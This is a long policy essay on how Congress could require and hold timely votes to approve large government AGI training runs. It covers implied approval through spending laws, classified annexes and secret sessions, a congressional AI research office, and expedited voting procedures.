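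Suppose an intelligence agency wants the model to analyse intercepted messages. It can't become a user, because paragraph 5 names the users. It might instead send 50 analysts to the department as project staff and call the messages test data, or give its questions to the department's own employees, who would type them in and send back the answers. Neither scheme adds an unauthorised user, but both fail because nobody may rely on the answers for anything except testing.

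The agency would need a separate approval, which might let 200 analysts use the model for one year on up to 10,000 chips. At the theoretical rate given earlier, those chips could produce about 400,000 tokens a second. If the first year went well, Congress could allow more analysts and chips in the next approval, which is how O'Keefe would expand a deployment.

### When a spending law counts as approval

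A president could also claim that Congress had already approved the run in some other law. Congress addressed a similar problem in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which generally requires the president to end hostilities 60 days after he must report them unless Congress authorises them. During the Vietnam War, a federal appeals court had treated military funding as evidence of consent, and Congress wanted to prevent that from happening again. Section 8(a), in the U.S. Code's *Interpretation of joint resolution*, forbids anyone to infer authority for hostilities from any law, including a spending law, unless that law specifically authorises them and states that it is meant to do so under the Resolution.

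Bill Clinton reported air strikes over Kosovo to Congress on 26 March 1999. A month later, a measure to authorise them failed in the House on a 213 to 213 vote. In May, Congress nevertheless passed an emergency spending law with more than $5 billion for the operation. The law did not mention the War Powers Resolution. Clinton kept bombing after the Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 25 May. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000) sets out the Justice Department's legal reasons for continuing.

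They argued that Congress had clearly meant the operation to continue, and that section 8(a) could not cancel that decision. Part of their evidence was a clause ordering Clinton to report within 30 days on the operation and the forces he planned to add, which they thought made sense only if Congress expected the bombing to go on. They therefore treated a reporting requirement that members had wanted for monitoring the war as evidence that Congress had authorised it.

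In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court had been much less willing to infer approval from funding. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when the government listed a small fish in the river, the snail darter, as endangered. Congress kept providing money, and its appropriations committees wrote that the agency should complete the dam. The Court stopped the dam by six votes to three, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. It held that the funding had not implicitly repealed the Endangered Species Act.

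The two cases differ in that Congress funded the dam through lump sums in laws that did not name it, whereas the 1999 law named the Kosovo operation. If Congress gave the Energy Department $7 billion for "artificial intelligence research", *TVA v. Hill* would strongly support the argument that the ban still applied. If it gave $7 billion for "the training run described in the president's budget" and required monthly progress reports, the president's lawyers could cite Kosovo to argue that Congress had approved the run by funding it.

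The Supreme Court has never decided whether funding can take the place of a war authorisation, as the lawyer Katherine Yon Ebright noted in Talking Points Memo's *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump’s Iran War*. Until it does, a president can act on his own lawyers' reading of the law. Members of Congress sued Clinton, but the courts dismissed the case because the members had not shown the concrete injury required for standing in federal court. The trial judge did remark in passing that the spending law was not an authorisation.

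The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has revived the argument over whether funding a war authorises it. In September the House voted 220 to 204 to end the hostilities while Republicans were trying to provide up to $73 billion for them, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*. Senator Angus King said of the war money that "it implicitly is an authorization", in Talking Points Memo's *For Trump, Emergency Cash from Congress Means Approval for More War*. Executive Functions' *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War* discusses one remedy, in which Congress provides the money and states clearly in the same law that it is not an authorisation. Every spending law for an AGI project should likewise state that the money is not approval to train or deploy a system.

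Older laws are easier to rule out as a source of approval. Ryan (2026) proposed an amendment, *Prohibition on Use of Force in or Against Iran*, to cut off money for the war unless Congress declared war or specifically authorised the fighting after the amendment became law. The second permanent rule above uses the same timing because the Energy Department might otherwise claim that its existing research powers already covered the run.

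### Blanket approval in a defence bill

Congress could also expressly approve far too much. A defence bill could include this sentence on page 900: "Notwithstanding the approval statute, the Secretary may train and deploy such AI systems as national security requires." This would permit every future training run and every use, and a member who noticed it might still vote for the bill because it also funded military pay.

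The bills are large enough. The Senate's draft defence spending bill for 2027 comes to nearly $1.1 trillion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In a separate package, the Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is more than six times the rental value of the Energy Department's run. Emergency bills also combine unrelated spending. Park (2026) found in *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* that the Iran war accounted for only about half of the $67.1 billion requested for the Pentagon, and the request also covered classified programmes.

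The Pentagon wants Congress to provide the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Senators can object to provisions in such a bill that have no real effect on the budget, and a provision that only gave permission to train AI would probably be open to that objection. Money for a named training run would be harder to challenge, so reconciliation is more likely to produce an implied approval than an express one.

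Each chamber could discourage blanket approvals by adopting a rule against considering any bill that approves a run or use without naming it, or that combines the approval with other business. Congress could still approve several similar runs together if the resolution named each one. The House majority often waives such rules in the same vote that sets the terms of debate, so the rule would be more effective in the Senate, particularly if waiving it took 60 votes.

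### What one Congress can require of the next

None of this can bind a later Congress, which has the same lawmaking power as the one that passed the ban. The Supreme Court accepted that principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). It also held in *Great Northern Railway v. United States* (1908) that an earlier statute about how to read laws cannot override the clear meaning of a later one. Congress therefore can't require its successors to use particular words, which the Court called "magical passwords" in a 1955 immigration case.

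Requiring express approval is still worthwhile because many laws are unclear. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that if a spending law is entirely ambiguous, its failure to mention the War Powers Resolution may show that Congress did not mean to authorise hostilities. A similar clause would make it harder to read approval into a lump sum for AI research or a vague sentence about American leadership. It would help less if Congress had knowingly funded a particular training run, and it would not help against a law that plainly overrode the ban.

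Congress passed a law of that kind for the Tellico Dam in 1979, a year after the Supreme Court had stopped the project. Congress added a provision to an energy and water spending bill ordering the Tennessee Valley Authority to finish the dam despite the Endangered Species Act. Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September, and the agency closed the gates in November.

Supporters of an approval requirement would have to watch for a provision like that in every spending and defence bill. The research office that O'Keefe wants inside Congress could search each bill for words that might approve a run, and publish what it found before members voted.

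## Debating and voting on classified material

The president would classify much of the submission for a large training run, but all 535 members of Congress would have to vote on the run. The government currently tells only certain committees about its most secret programmes, and sometimes only eight members of Congress.

### What Congress hears about secret programmes now

People with a top secret clearance can learn about a special access programme only if officials have also put them on its access list. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the defence secretary to report on the Pentagon's programmes to the defence committees by 1 March each year. He may omit details if he thinks including them would harm national security, but he must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Pentagon must also notify the committees at least 30 days before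 starting a new programme.

A similar rule covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code, the agency's head can waive the 30-day wait. If the department placed its AGI project in that agency, it could explain the waiver to the committees' leaders and start at once.

The covert-action statute, which Deeks would use as a model for AI, normally requires the president to tell both intelligence committees before a secret operation abroad. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* lets him tell only eight leaders, the most senior Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The other committee members get only a general description. The president must give the eight leaders written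 reasons for the restriction. After 180 days, he must either give the full committees access or give the eight leaders new reasons, and he can renew the restriction this way indefinitely.

Congress created the eight-leader rule in 1980, after President Jimmy Carter told neither intelligence committee in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* say the leaders cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the briefing with committee colleagues. The Congressional Research Service (2019) also reports that observers described some past limited briefings as oral and often cursory.

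A training run in an American data centre is not a covert action, so the eight leaders might never hear about it under that law. Even if they did, their agreement would have no legal force under *Chadha* and could not replace a vote. Senator Howard Baker also made sure the 1980 law stated that Congress had no power to approve covert actions. The president could brief the eight and then ask both chambers to vote. But at least 214 representatives and 47 senators would have to vote yes without knowing what the leaders knew, and a leader who had seen alarming test results could not explain to the other members why they should vote no.

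### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

Congress financed the Manhattan Project on that kind of trust. Officials first paid for it with money Congress had given the Army for other purposes. In 1944 they wanted $800 million for the bomb, and the war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked congressional leaders to hide the money. It went into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight lawmakers knew what it was for. She found no questions about the item in the record of the floor debates.

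Many more members knew that the Army was building something enormous. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, told Stimson in a memorandum that the project employed 120,000 people and that members were hearing about it from their constituents. He had just asked a House subcommittee to let the War Department move more money to it. In a closed session he said the project had already cost $1.2 billion but refused to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object.

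Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another subcommittee, was less willing to wait and said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and industrial plant, which he thought would satisfy Engel for now. Engel could have used those figures to check whether the Army was paying too much for roads, but not to decide whether the country should build an atomic bomb.

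Officials kept most of Congress ignorant of the atomic bomb, but the secret still reached the Soviet Union, the main US rival after the war, because Soviet spies worked inside the project. In 1944 officials still believed they had prevented any serious espionage, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The project also led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Members of Congress could have leaked too. House Speaker Sam Rayburn once caught a congressman who knew about the project talking to a reporter, and persuaded the reporter not to publish.

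### Letting every member read the submission

Members of Congress have access to classified material by virtue of their office and do not need security clearances. House members sign an oath of secrecy before they see classified material. In practice, agencies often decide which members need to know something, and committees control the documents they hold.

Congress can require wider access by law. A 1991 act ordered agencies to give the intelligence committees, on request, information about American service members who were prisoners or missing. It also ordered the committees to make that information available, under the committees' security rules, to any other member of Congress who asked. An approval statute could give every member the same right to read a submission. It should also start the review period only when the documents are available to all members.

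If the classified part takes three hours to read and the secure rooms in the Capitol have 20 seats in total, all 535 members could read it in about 80 hours, or eight ten-hour days. Getting them to read it would be harder than finding the time and space. *Classified Legislation* (Rudesill, 2016) reports that committees already invite members to read the classified documents that accompany defence and intelligence bills, but few accept.

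Members who have read the submission also need somewhere to discuss it. The Constitution's Journal Clause requires each chamber to publish a record of its proceedings, "excepting such Parts as may in their Judgment require Secrecy". Both chambers can therefore debate in secret. In the Senate, one senator can force a secret session if another seconds the motion. In the House, a member must announce that they have confidential information, and a majority must then agree to hear it.

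The Senate met in secret 57 times between 1929 and December 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. Seventeen of those sessions concerned impeachments, and at least nine concerned particular weapons. In June 1984 senators discussed anti-satellite missiles in secret while considering the annual defence bill, which restricted tests of those missiles. They also met in secret in November 2006, before Congress passed the Hyde Act on nuclear cooperation with India. Two of the precedents for an approval requirement therefore involved secret debate.

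The House has much less practice with secret sessions. From 1831 through 2008 it held only four, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 2008, and it rejected three requests for one on a single day in 2007. An approval statute should guarantee a secret session in the House if, say, 20 representatives ask for one, and in the Senate if five senators do. Otherwise a House majority that supported the president could refuse to let opponents discuss the classified test results.

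Leaks would still be a risk. A chamber can fine, censure or expel a member who reveals what happened in a secret session. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could read a secret aloud on the floor and face punishment only from other senators. Rudesill wrote in 2016 that no classified annex had ever leaked. Few members read the annexes, though, and an AGI submission would have hundreds of readers. Some details, such as the names of staff who can access the weights, should probably be left out of the submission and given only to the committees' security staff.

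### Secret laws and classified annexes

Congress could try to keep the approval itself secret, as it once did with a law about Florida. In January 1811 it authorised President James Madison to take over Spanish territory east of the Perdido River if the local authorities agreed to hand it over or if a foreign government tried to occupy it. The text, in U.S. Congress' *Eleventh Congress. Resolution and Acts. 1811*, let him use the army and navy and gave him $100,000.

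Both chambers passed the Florida act in secret session. On 3 March they passed another act that barred anyone from printing either one before the end of the next session unless Madison ordered it. The government did not officially publish the Florida act until 1818. Before then, George Mathews, one of Madison's agents, exceeded his instructions by backing a revolt in East Florida, and Madison disowned him. Because the act was secret, the public could not compare what Mathews had done with what Congress had allowed.

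A secret joint resolution permitting a training run would have the same defect. Engineers might not know which conditions they had to meet, and auditors without access could not check whether the project had met them. A new Congress might not know the approval existed.

Since the late 1970s Congress has used the less secretive method of passing a public law that refers to a classified document, usually called an annex or schedule. The yearly intelligence act, for example, publicly authorises spending in the amount listed in a classified schedule. The president signs only the public law, so the classified document has legal force only if the public text grants it. Rudesill counted 124 such provisions in 68 laws over 36 years. Congress wrote more of them between 2011 and 2015 than between 1977 and 1992.

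Most annexes do not have the force of law, however. A congressional intelligence committee staff member explained in FAS's *ODNI* that the spending schedules are legally binding, but that most annexes contain only the committee's opinions and directions. Agencies follow them anyway, because the same committees will decide next year's budget. That is a weak reason for a president to obey a limit on an AGI project he considers urgent, so the public resolution should state that its annex is binding.

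In Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*, Rudesill distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. The public knows that a shallow secret, such as an annex, exists but not what it contains. With a deep secret, such as the Florida act, even its existence is hidden. He argues that a democracy can accept more secrecy about facts than about law, because the public needs to know what rules its government follows.

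His main rule for annexes is that public law should prevail over secret law, and that a secret text should not give the government more power than the public would expect from the published one. For an AGI project, the annex could therefore tighten the approval but not loosen it. If the public resolution permits 5.5×10²⁷ operations, for testing only, the annex could ban certain training data or require a particular test halfway through. A clause in the annex letting an intelligence agency use the model for real work would be void.

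Rudesill also thinks secret law should not create crimes. Any condition that could send an official to prison should therefore be in the public text. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, wants courts to adopt a rule against secret law that only a clear statement could overcome. Under such a rule, a vague reference to "classified guidance" would probably not make an annex binding.

The public resolution should identify the annex by date and include its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Anyone with access to the annex could later check that the project was following the version Congress had approved. In a 2016 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Rudesill proposed that secret laws should expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years. That would suit most test results, since a model is likely to be out of date by then, but the conditions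 that protect the weights should last as long as the weights exist.

### Does the president control who sees secrets?

A president might cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) in refusing to show the submission to all 535 members of Congress. The Navy dismissed Thomas Egan from his job at a submarine base after denying him a security clearance, partly because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the denial. It also wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

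That sentence is broad, but the case was about an employee's appeal, and Congress had not asked to see anything. The Court also said that judges are reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has often done so. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, has set its own rules since 1946 on which nuclear information is secret and who may have it. The covert-action law is more cautious, requiring reports to Congress but allowing "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources and methods. The Congressional Research Service reads it as recognising that a president may have constitutional authority to withhold advance notice.

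An approval requirement avoids much of this argument because it does not order the president to disclose anything. He may keep the submission from Congress, but then the ban stays in force. This gives him a reason to share information, whereas under a notice rule he could withhold it and still proceed. His lawyers could still argue that Congress was using the ban to force him to disclose information he was entitled to protect. That argument would be strongest for military uses and weakest for a training run that Congress had funded.

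*Egan* could cause more problems with staff clearances. Members of Congress need no clearances, but their aides do, and executive agencies grant them. A president who wanted to win the vote easily could delay clearances for his opponents' expert advisers by months. The statute could set a deadline for each clearance decision and pause the review period while any application was overdue.

The president could classify information merely because it was embarrassing, such as a failed safety test. The statute should therefore list what must always be public, including the size of the training run, its purpose and whether any of the project's technical staff objected. The House already has a procedure for disputes over secrecy. If its intelligence committee wants to publish classified information and the president personally objects, the committee can ask the House to meet in secret and decide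 whether to release it.

### Three ways to hold the vote

Congress would gain little by trying to hide a large training run. The Energy Department's million chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a foreign government could see the data centre and its power lines from space. Secrecy is more valuable for the training methods, gaps in the building's security and any test results that would help someone build a weapon.

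| Design | What a rival state learns | What voters cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public resolution with a classified annex | That the run may go ahead, its dates and its maximum size | Test results, security details and some conditions |
| Secret session with a published result | That Congress approved or refused a run | The terms, the arguments and the evidence |
| Public vote on a summary | Whatever the president puts in the summary | Whatever he leaves out |

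If Congress used a public resolution with a classified annex, it could publish much of the earlier Energy Department example unchanged. Publishing the limit on operations, the dates, the ban on outside networks and the testing-only rule would reveal little that China could not estimate. The annex would contain the site's exact location, the testers' names and the details of each training stage. If Congress considered even the size of the run sensitive, it could publish a higher ceiling and put the real limit in the annex. Voters would then know that the run could not exceed the published ceiling, but they would not know the actual limit.

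In the second design, members would debate and vote on a classified resolution behind closed doors, and each chamber would publish only the result and how each member voted. Members could talk frankly about the evidence, and a rival would learn less than under any other design. But voters would know that their senator had voted yes without knowing what the resolution allowed, and project staff who saw a breach might not recognise it. This design would have the same main fault as the Florida act.

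A public vote on a summary would be the simplest option because members would not have to read anything secret, but it would also give the president the most control over what they knew. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise the invasion of Iraq, the intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and a shorter public version. The public version left out many of the agencies' doubts, and few members appear to have read the classified one. Three years later, more than two years into the war, Democrats forced the Senate into a secret session about that intelligence.

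The best choice is probably for each chamber to hold questions and debate in secret session, then return to open session to vote on a public resolution with a binding annex. Under any of the designs, China would learn from a published refusal that the largest American run was on hold. Congress could delay the announcement, but that would hide the decision from voters, and a foreign government might still notice that the data centre was idle.

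### Who would explain the evidence to members

Most members could not tell from a table of test results whether a model was dangerous. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff, secure computers and a place where members could try a system before they voted on it. The office would run some of its own tests, but O'Keefe expects it to rely heavily on tests by others, so its staff would need to be able to recognize a badly designed one. He does not want Congress to depend on the executive branch's AI testing bodies for this.

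He would divide the office into majority and minority staff, with some shared nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. Members would get advice from people they trusted, but each party could hire experts who already agreed with it. The shared experts should therefore run the tests and write one account of the results, and the party staff should advise members on how to vote.

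Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as a technical office whose staff was not divided by party. It answered to a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1984 it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had used classified research to assess Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide policy. The Pentagon wanted the office to withdraw the study, but the office refused. An AI office would need the same independence.

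A new Republican majority ended the technology office's funding in 1995. The office's critics thought its reports arrived too late to be useful. An AI office would have to work faster, because a vote might be only weeks away, and it could if the project had to let the office's staff follow the work from the start. Cost is a poor reason not to create one, since the old office cost about $22 million in its last year, which would pay for 11 hours of the Energy Department's run at the rental price used earlier.

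Some members could also specialise. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for a temporary joint committee to address the danger of automated AI research. Such a committee could question the project's leaders once on behalf of both chambers. Its members would have time to learn the subject and could explain the submission to their colleagues in the secret sessions.

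The existing committees on defence, intelligence, energy, science and commerce would probably resist losing authority to a new committee. A temporary committee might also lose its experienced members just as the project grew. If it had equal numbers from each party, it might fail to agree on anything. In 2011 Congress set up a joint committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to reduce the deficit, and it failed to produce a plan even though failure would trigger automatic spending cuts.

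Members who work closely with a project may also become its advocates. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, had the right to know almost everything about the nuclear programme and could send bills to both chambers. It gained expertise but also became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee should therefore advise on a submission without being able to block it or keep it from other members. Its chairs and some of its seats could change with each Congress, while the research office kept the technical knowledge.

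## Making Congress vote in time

AI models improve within weeks, while Congress often takes months to vote. How much that matters depends on when the president sends his submission, how the statute counts days, and whether anyone in Congress can block a vote.

### How fast AI development moves

The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI (updated 5 November 2026). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. It would grow by about 14 per cent during a 30-day review and by nearly half during a 90-day one.

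The models' abilities are growing quickly too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. If that length keeps doubling roughly every four months, as it has recently, it will grow about 1.7 times during a 90-day review. Members of Congress might read in March that the best models could do ten-hour programming tasks half the time, and by their vote at the end of May the figure could be about 17 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks, so it is a weaker guide to other kinds of work.

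A 90-day review would take longer than most leading AI models have recently stayed ahead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has stayed ahead for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

But new models appear this often because several companies work on several models at once, and each model takes far longer than seven weeks to build. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, slightly less than the Energy Department's would need in the earlier example, takes about two years to build, so a 90-day review would last about an eighth as long as construction.

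Training runs are also getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would do better. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a margin of error from August 2025 to September 2029. A 30-day wait would add only a ninth to a nine-month run.

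### How often Congress would have to vote

Suppose the statute requires a new vote whenever the project plans a run that is some multiple of the largest one Congress has approved. If the project keeps up with the trend, the time until the next vote is

months = 12 × log(multiple) ÷ log(yearly growth).

If growth is fivefold a year, reaching a run twice as large takes 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 5.2 months. The table gives results for other multiples and for slower growth of 2.5 times a year. Its third column assumes that task length doubles every four months.

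| New vote when a run is | Next vote at fivefold growth | Growth in task length by then | Next vote at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 5 months | 2.4 times | 9 months |
| Four times as large | 10 months | 6 times | 18 months |
| Ten times as large | 17 months | 20 times | 30 months |

With a multiple of two, Congress would vote more than twice a year, and a 90-day review would take up over half the time between votes. With a multiple of ten, members might not vote again until models could do tasks 20 times as long. A multiple of four looks like the best compromise. After approving the run of 5×10²⁷ operations, Congress would vote again before a run of 2×10²⁸ operations. A capability test could trigger an earlier vote if a smaller run produced an unexpectedly capable model.

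The slower rate may prove more realistic. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and the leading companies have outpaced that by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI notes that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. A government project would probably grow in jumps anyway, because each expansion would require a new data centre.

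### Which days count

A statute that gives Congress 30 days to vote has to define what counts as a day. Calendar days include weekends and recesses. Session days are days when a chamber meets (the House counts legislative days, which end when it adjourns). Days of continuous session are calendar days excluding any recess of more than three days, and a chamber can keep that count running during a recess by meeting for a few minutes every third day.

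If a chamber meets 140 days a year, 30 session days take about 78 calendar days, and 90 take nearly eight months.

The next table applies these rules to the Energy Department's run. It assumes that the department's million chips are ready on 1 June 2027, that Congress uses the whole review period, and that the president signs at once. The recess lasts five weeks from 31 July. The last column shows what the idle chips would cost to rent at the price used earlier, which comes to $48 million a day.

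| President submits | Review period | Training starts | Training ends | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 30 calendar days | 1 July | 23 November | $1.4 billion |
| 1 June | 90 calendar days | 30 August | 22 January 2028 | $4.3 billion |
| 1 June | 90 days of continuous session, with the recess | 4 October | 26 February 2028 | $6 billion |
| 1 March | 90 calendar days | 1 June | 24 October | None |

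The submission date matters more than the length of the review. If the president submits the plan in March, even a 90-day review will end before the chips are ready.

These figures also overstate the costs, because the department could use the chips for smaller experiments while it waited. It might also recover some of the lost time by using newer algorithms, which Epoch AI estimates become about three times as efficient each year. After a 90-day wait, the department might need 24 per cent less computing to train an equally good model. That would shorten the run from 145 days to 111, so it would finish 56 days late instead of 90. This would work only if the department's engineers could adopt the new methods at short notice and the approval allowed them to.

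Calendar days are the best choice for an AGI project, because leaders who wanted a recess would have to hold the vote first. Members sometimes ask leaders to delay a recess for legislation, as some House Democrats did in September 2026 when they called on Speaker Mike Johnson to wait until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

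### Forcing a vote

Most bills never reach a vote, usually because a committee does nothing with them. An expedited procedure removes the points at which a few members could stall the resolution. Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or “Fast-Track” Legislative Procedures* (2015) lists the usual elements, which a statute for an AGI project could fit into 30 calendar days:

1. By day 2, the majority leader of each chamber introduces the joint resolution in a form that the statute prescribes. If a leader refuses, any member may introduce it.
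2. The committees have until day 14 to hold hearings and make a recommendation. After that the resolution leaves them automatically, even if they have done nothing.
3. Any member may then ask the chamber to take it up, and the chamber votes on that request without debate.
4. Debate lasts at most ten hours, and nobody may offer amendments.
5. The first chamber votes by day 25. The second takes up the same text without sending it to committee, and votes by day 30.

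The limit on debate also prevents a filibuster, in which 41 senators could block approval by refusing to end debate. If every Republican supported him, Trump would need 16 votes from the Democratic side to reach 60 in the new Senate, but only seven to reach 51. An expedited procedure therefore makes approval easier as well as faster, which some supporters of the requirement may dislike. But if debate were unlimited, a minority of senators could stop the project without having to vote against it.

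A fast-track procedure that leaves out one step can fail to force a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* gives the example of two trade bills from the late 1990s that limited debate and barred amendments on certain resolutions, but only if a committee chose to send those resolutions to the floor. The committees that wrote the bills probably did this on purpose, to keep the power to block any resolution they disliked.

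The War Powers Resolution has a different gap, because its fast procedure for measures to bring troops home exists only in the Senate, according to *War Powers Resolution*, a guide to the law's timetables. When a senator introduces such a measure, the Foreign Relations Committee has ten days of continuous session to report it. If it doesn't, any senator can move to take the measure away from the committee. A statute for an AGI project would need a fast procedure in both chambers, because a fast procedure in only one would achieve very little.

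It also needs a single deadline for all the committees that receive the submission, because they already protect their jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee on AI in November 2026.

### Congress can ignore its own deadline

The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a statutory expedited procedure binds a chamber no more than its other rules do. The Congressional Research Service says each chamber may "enforce, amend, waive, suspend, ignore, or even repeal" it. The House can set the procedure aside by majority vote on a resolution from its Rules Committee. The Senate can waive it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse.

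The House has canceled a voting deadline when a president needed its approval. The Trade Act of 1974 sets deadlines for Congress to vote on trade agreements, and in April 2008 George W. Bush used the act to submit an agreement with Colombia that Democratic leaders opposed. Within days the House voted 224 to 195 to cancel the deadline for that agreement, and Congress did not approve it until October 2011.

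In March 2025 a Republican House did the same to help President Trump. Democrats wanted to force a vote on ending the emergency he had declared to justify tariffs on Canada and Mexico, and the law gave a committee 15 calendar days to act. The House resolved that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose.

Under an approval requirement, switching off the deadline would leave the ban in place, just as doing so left the Colombia agreement unapproved. A House majority that opposed the president could therefore stop a training run without voting on it directly, and no court would make it vote. The expedited procedure would still do some good, because the majority would have to remove the deadline in a public vote that its members would have to defend.

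### What members lose if they cannot amend

The ban on amendments exists because both chambers must pass the same text. If the House limited a training run to 4×10²⁷ operations and the Senate to 5×10²⁷, they would have to negotiate and might miss the deadline.

But if members can only vote yes or no on terms the president has written, he decides which conditions go into the approval. He might leave out the ban on outside networks, and Congress would have to accept the omission or reject the whole run. O'Keefe wants Congress to be able to change the terms, which a strict ban on amendments would prevent.

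For trade agreements, Congress deals with this by holding a "mock markup" before the formal submission. Committees debate and amend the president's draft as if it were an ordinary bill. He does not have to accept their changes, but he has a reason to because he wants their votes. A statute for an AGI project could require the president to send the committees a draft 30 days before the formal submission.

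Congress could also let the lead committees of the two chambers agree to add stricter conditions before day 14, and bar amendments after that. If the committees could not agree, the president's text would go to the floor unchanged, so they could not hold up the vote. The full chambers would still decide whether to accept any added conditions.

### A current bill with a deadline

*H.R. 6971*, which Representative Mike Rogers (R-Alabama) introduced on 7 January 2026, would require Congress to approve major executive orders and major regulations before they take effect. It is a useful model because it combines this requirement with a detailed expedited procedure.

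After the president submits a major order, the majority leaders would have three session days to introduce a resolution that nobody could amend. Committees could hold it for at most 15 session days. The Senate would have to vote within the next 15 session days, after at most two hours of debate. These limits add up to 33 session days, or about 86 calendar days if the Senate meets 140 days a year. In the House, members could call up the resolution only on the second and fourth Thursdays of each month.

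If Congress had not enacted the resolution within 70 session days, which could take six months, the order would fail. Nobody could use the fast procedure for the same order again until a new Congress met. That restriction would be too harsh for an AGI project. If Congress rejected a run in February 2027 because the building's security was weak, and the project fixed it by May, the project could not get another guaranteed vote until 2029. A statute should treat a plan with important changes as a new submission.

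The bill's requirement that each chamber vote by the last day of the review period is worth copying. The bill also gives any order that Congress receives in the last 60 session days of the year a second review in the next session, starting on the 15th session day. For an AGI project this could mean waiting until February, so the second review should start as soon as the new session does.

As written, the bill would do little to restrain an AGI project. The Energy Department could begin a training run on the secretary's instructions, without an executive order. Even if the president issued an order, he could put it into effect for 90 days without Congress's approval by declaring it necessary for national security. The training run would be more than half finished by the end of those 90 days. The bill will also lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress convenes.

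### Starting earlier or voting less often

The simplest way to avoid delay is for the president to submit the plan early. The project will know about a very large run long before it begins, since it has to order the chips and build the data centre. But a plan sent nine months ahead might describe test results from a model that is two generations out of date by the time the run begins. The president should therefore update the plan shortly before the vote, and the approval should lapse if new tests reveal a dangerous ability before training starts.

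Congress could also approve several runs in one resolution, which might name three, of 5×10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 2×10²⁸ operations. On the fivefold trend, the last would begin about ten months after the first, when models could do tasks six times as long. Members would therefore be approving the last run based on evidence from much weaker systems. The resolution could allow each later run only if the previous model's test scores stayed below published limits. That condition would have to take effect automatically, without a committee's decision.

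Staged approval gives members better evidence. Suppose the first resolution lets the Energy Department train only to the halfway point, 2.5×10²⁷ operations, which it would reach after about 72 days. The department tests the partly trained model on day 29, a fifth of the way through the full run, and the president sends Congress the results a week later. Training continues during a 30-day review, which ends on day 66. That leaves six days for the president to sign the next resolution before the run reaches its limit, so the chips stand idle only if Congress refuses.

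Hastings-Woodhouse also wants formal checkpoints before each stage of development, but she would have the expert board decide. The drawback for Congress is that members would find it harder to refuse a run that had already cost billions of dollars, as with the MX.

The most drastic remedy is approval by default, in which the run may go ahead after 30 days unless Congress objects. Congress has closed military bases this way. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution rejecting the whole list, which it never did.

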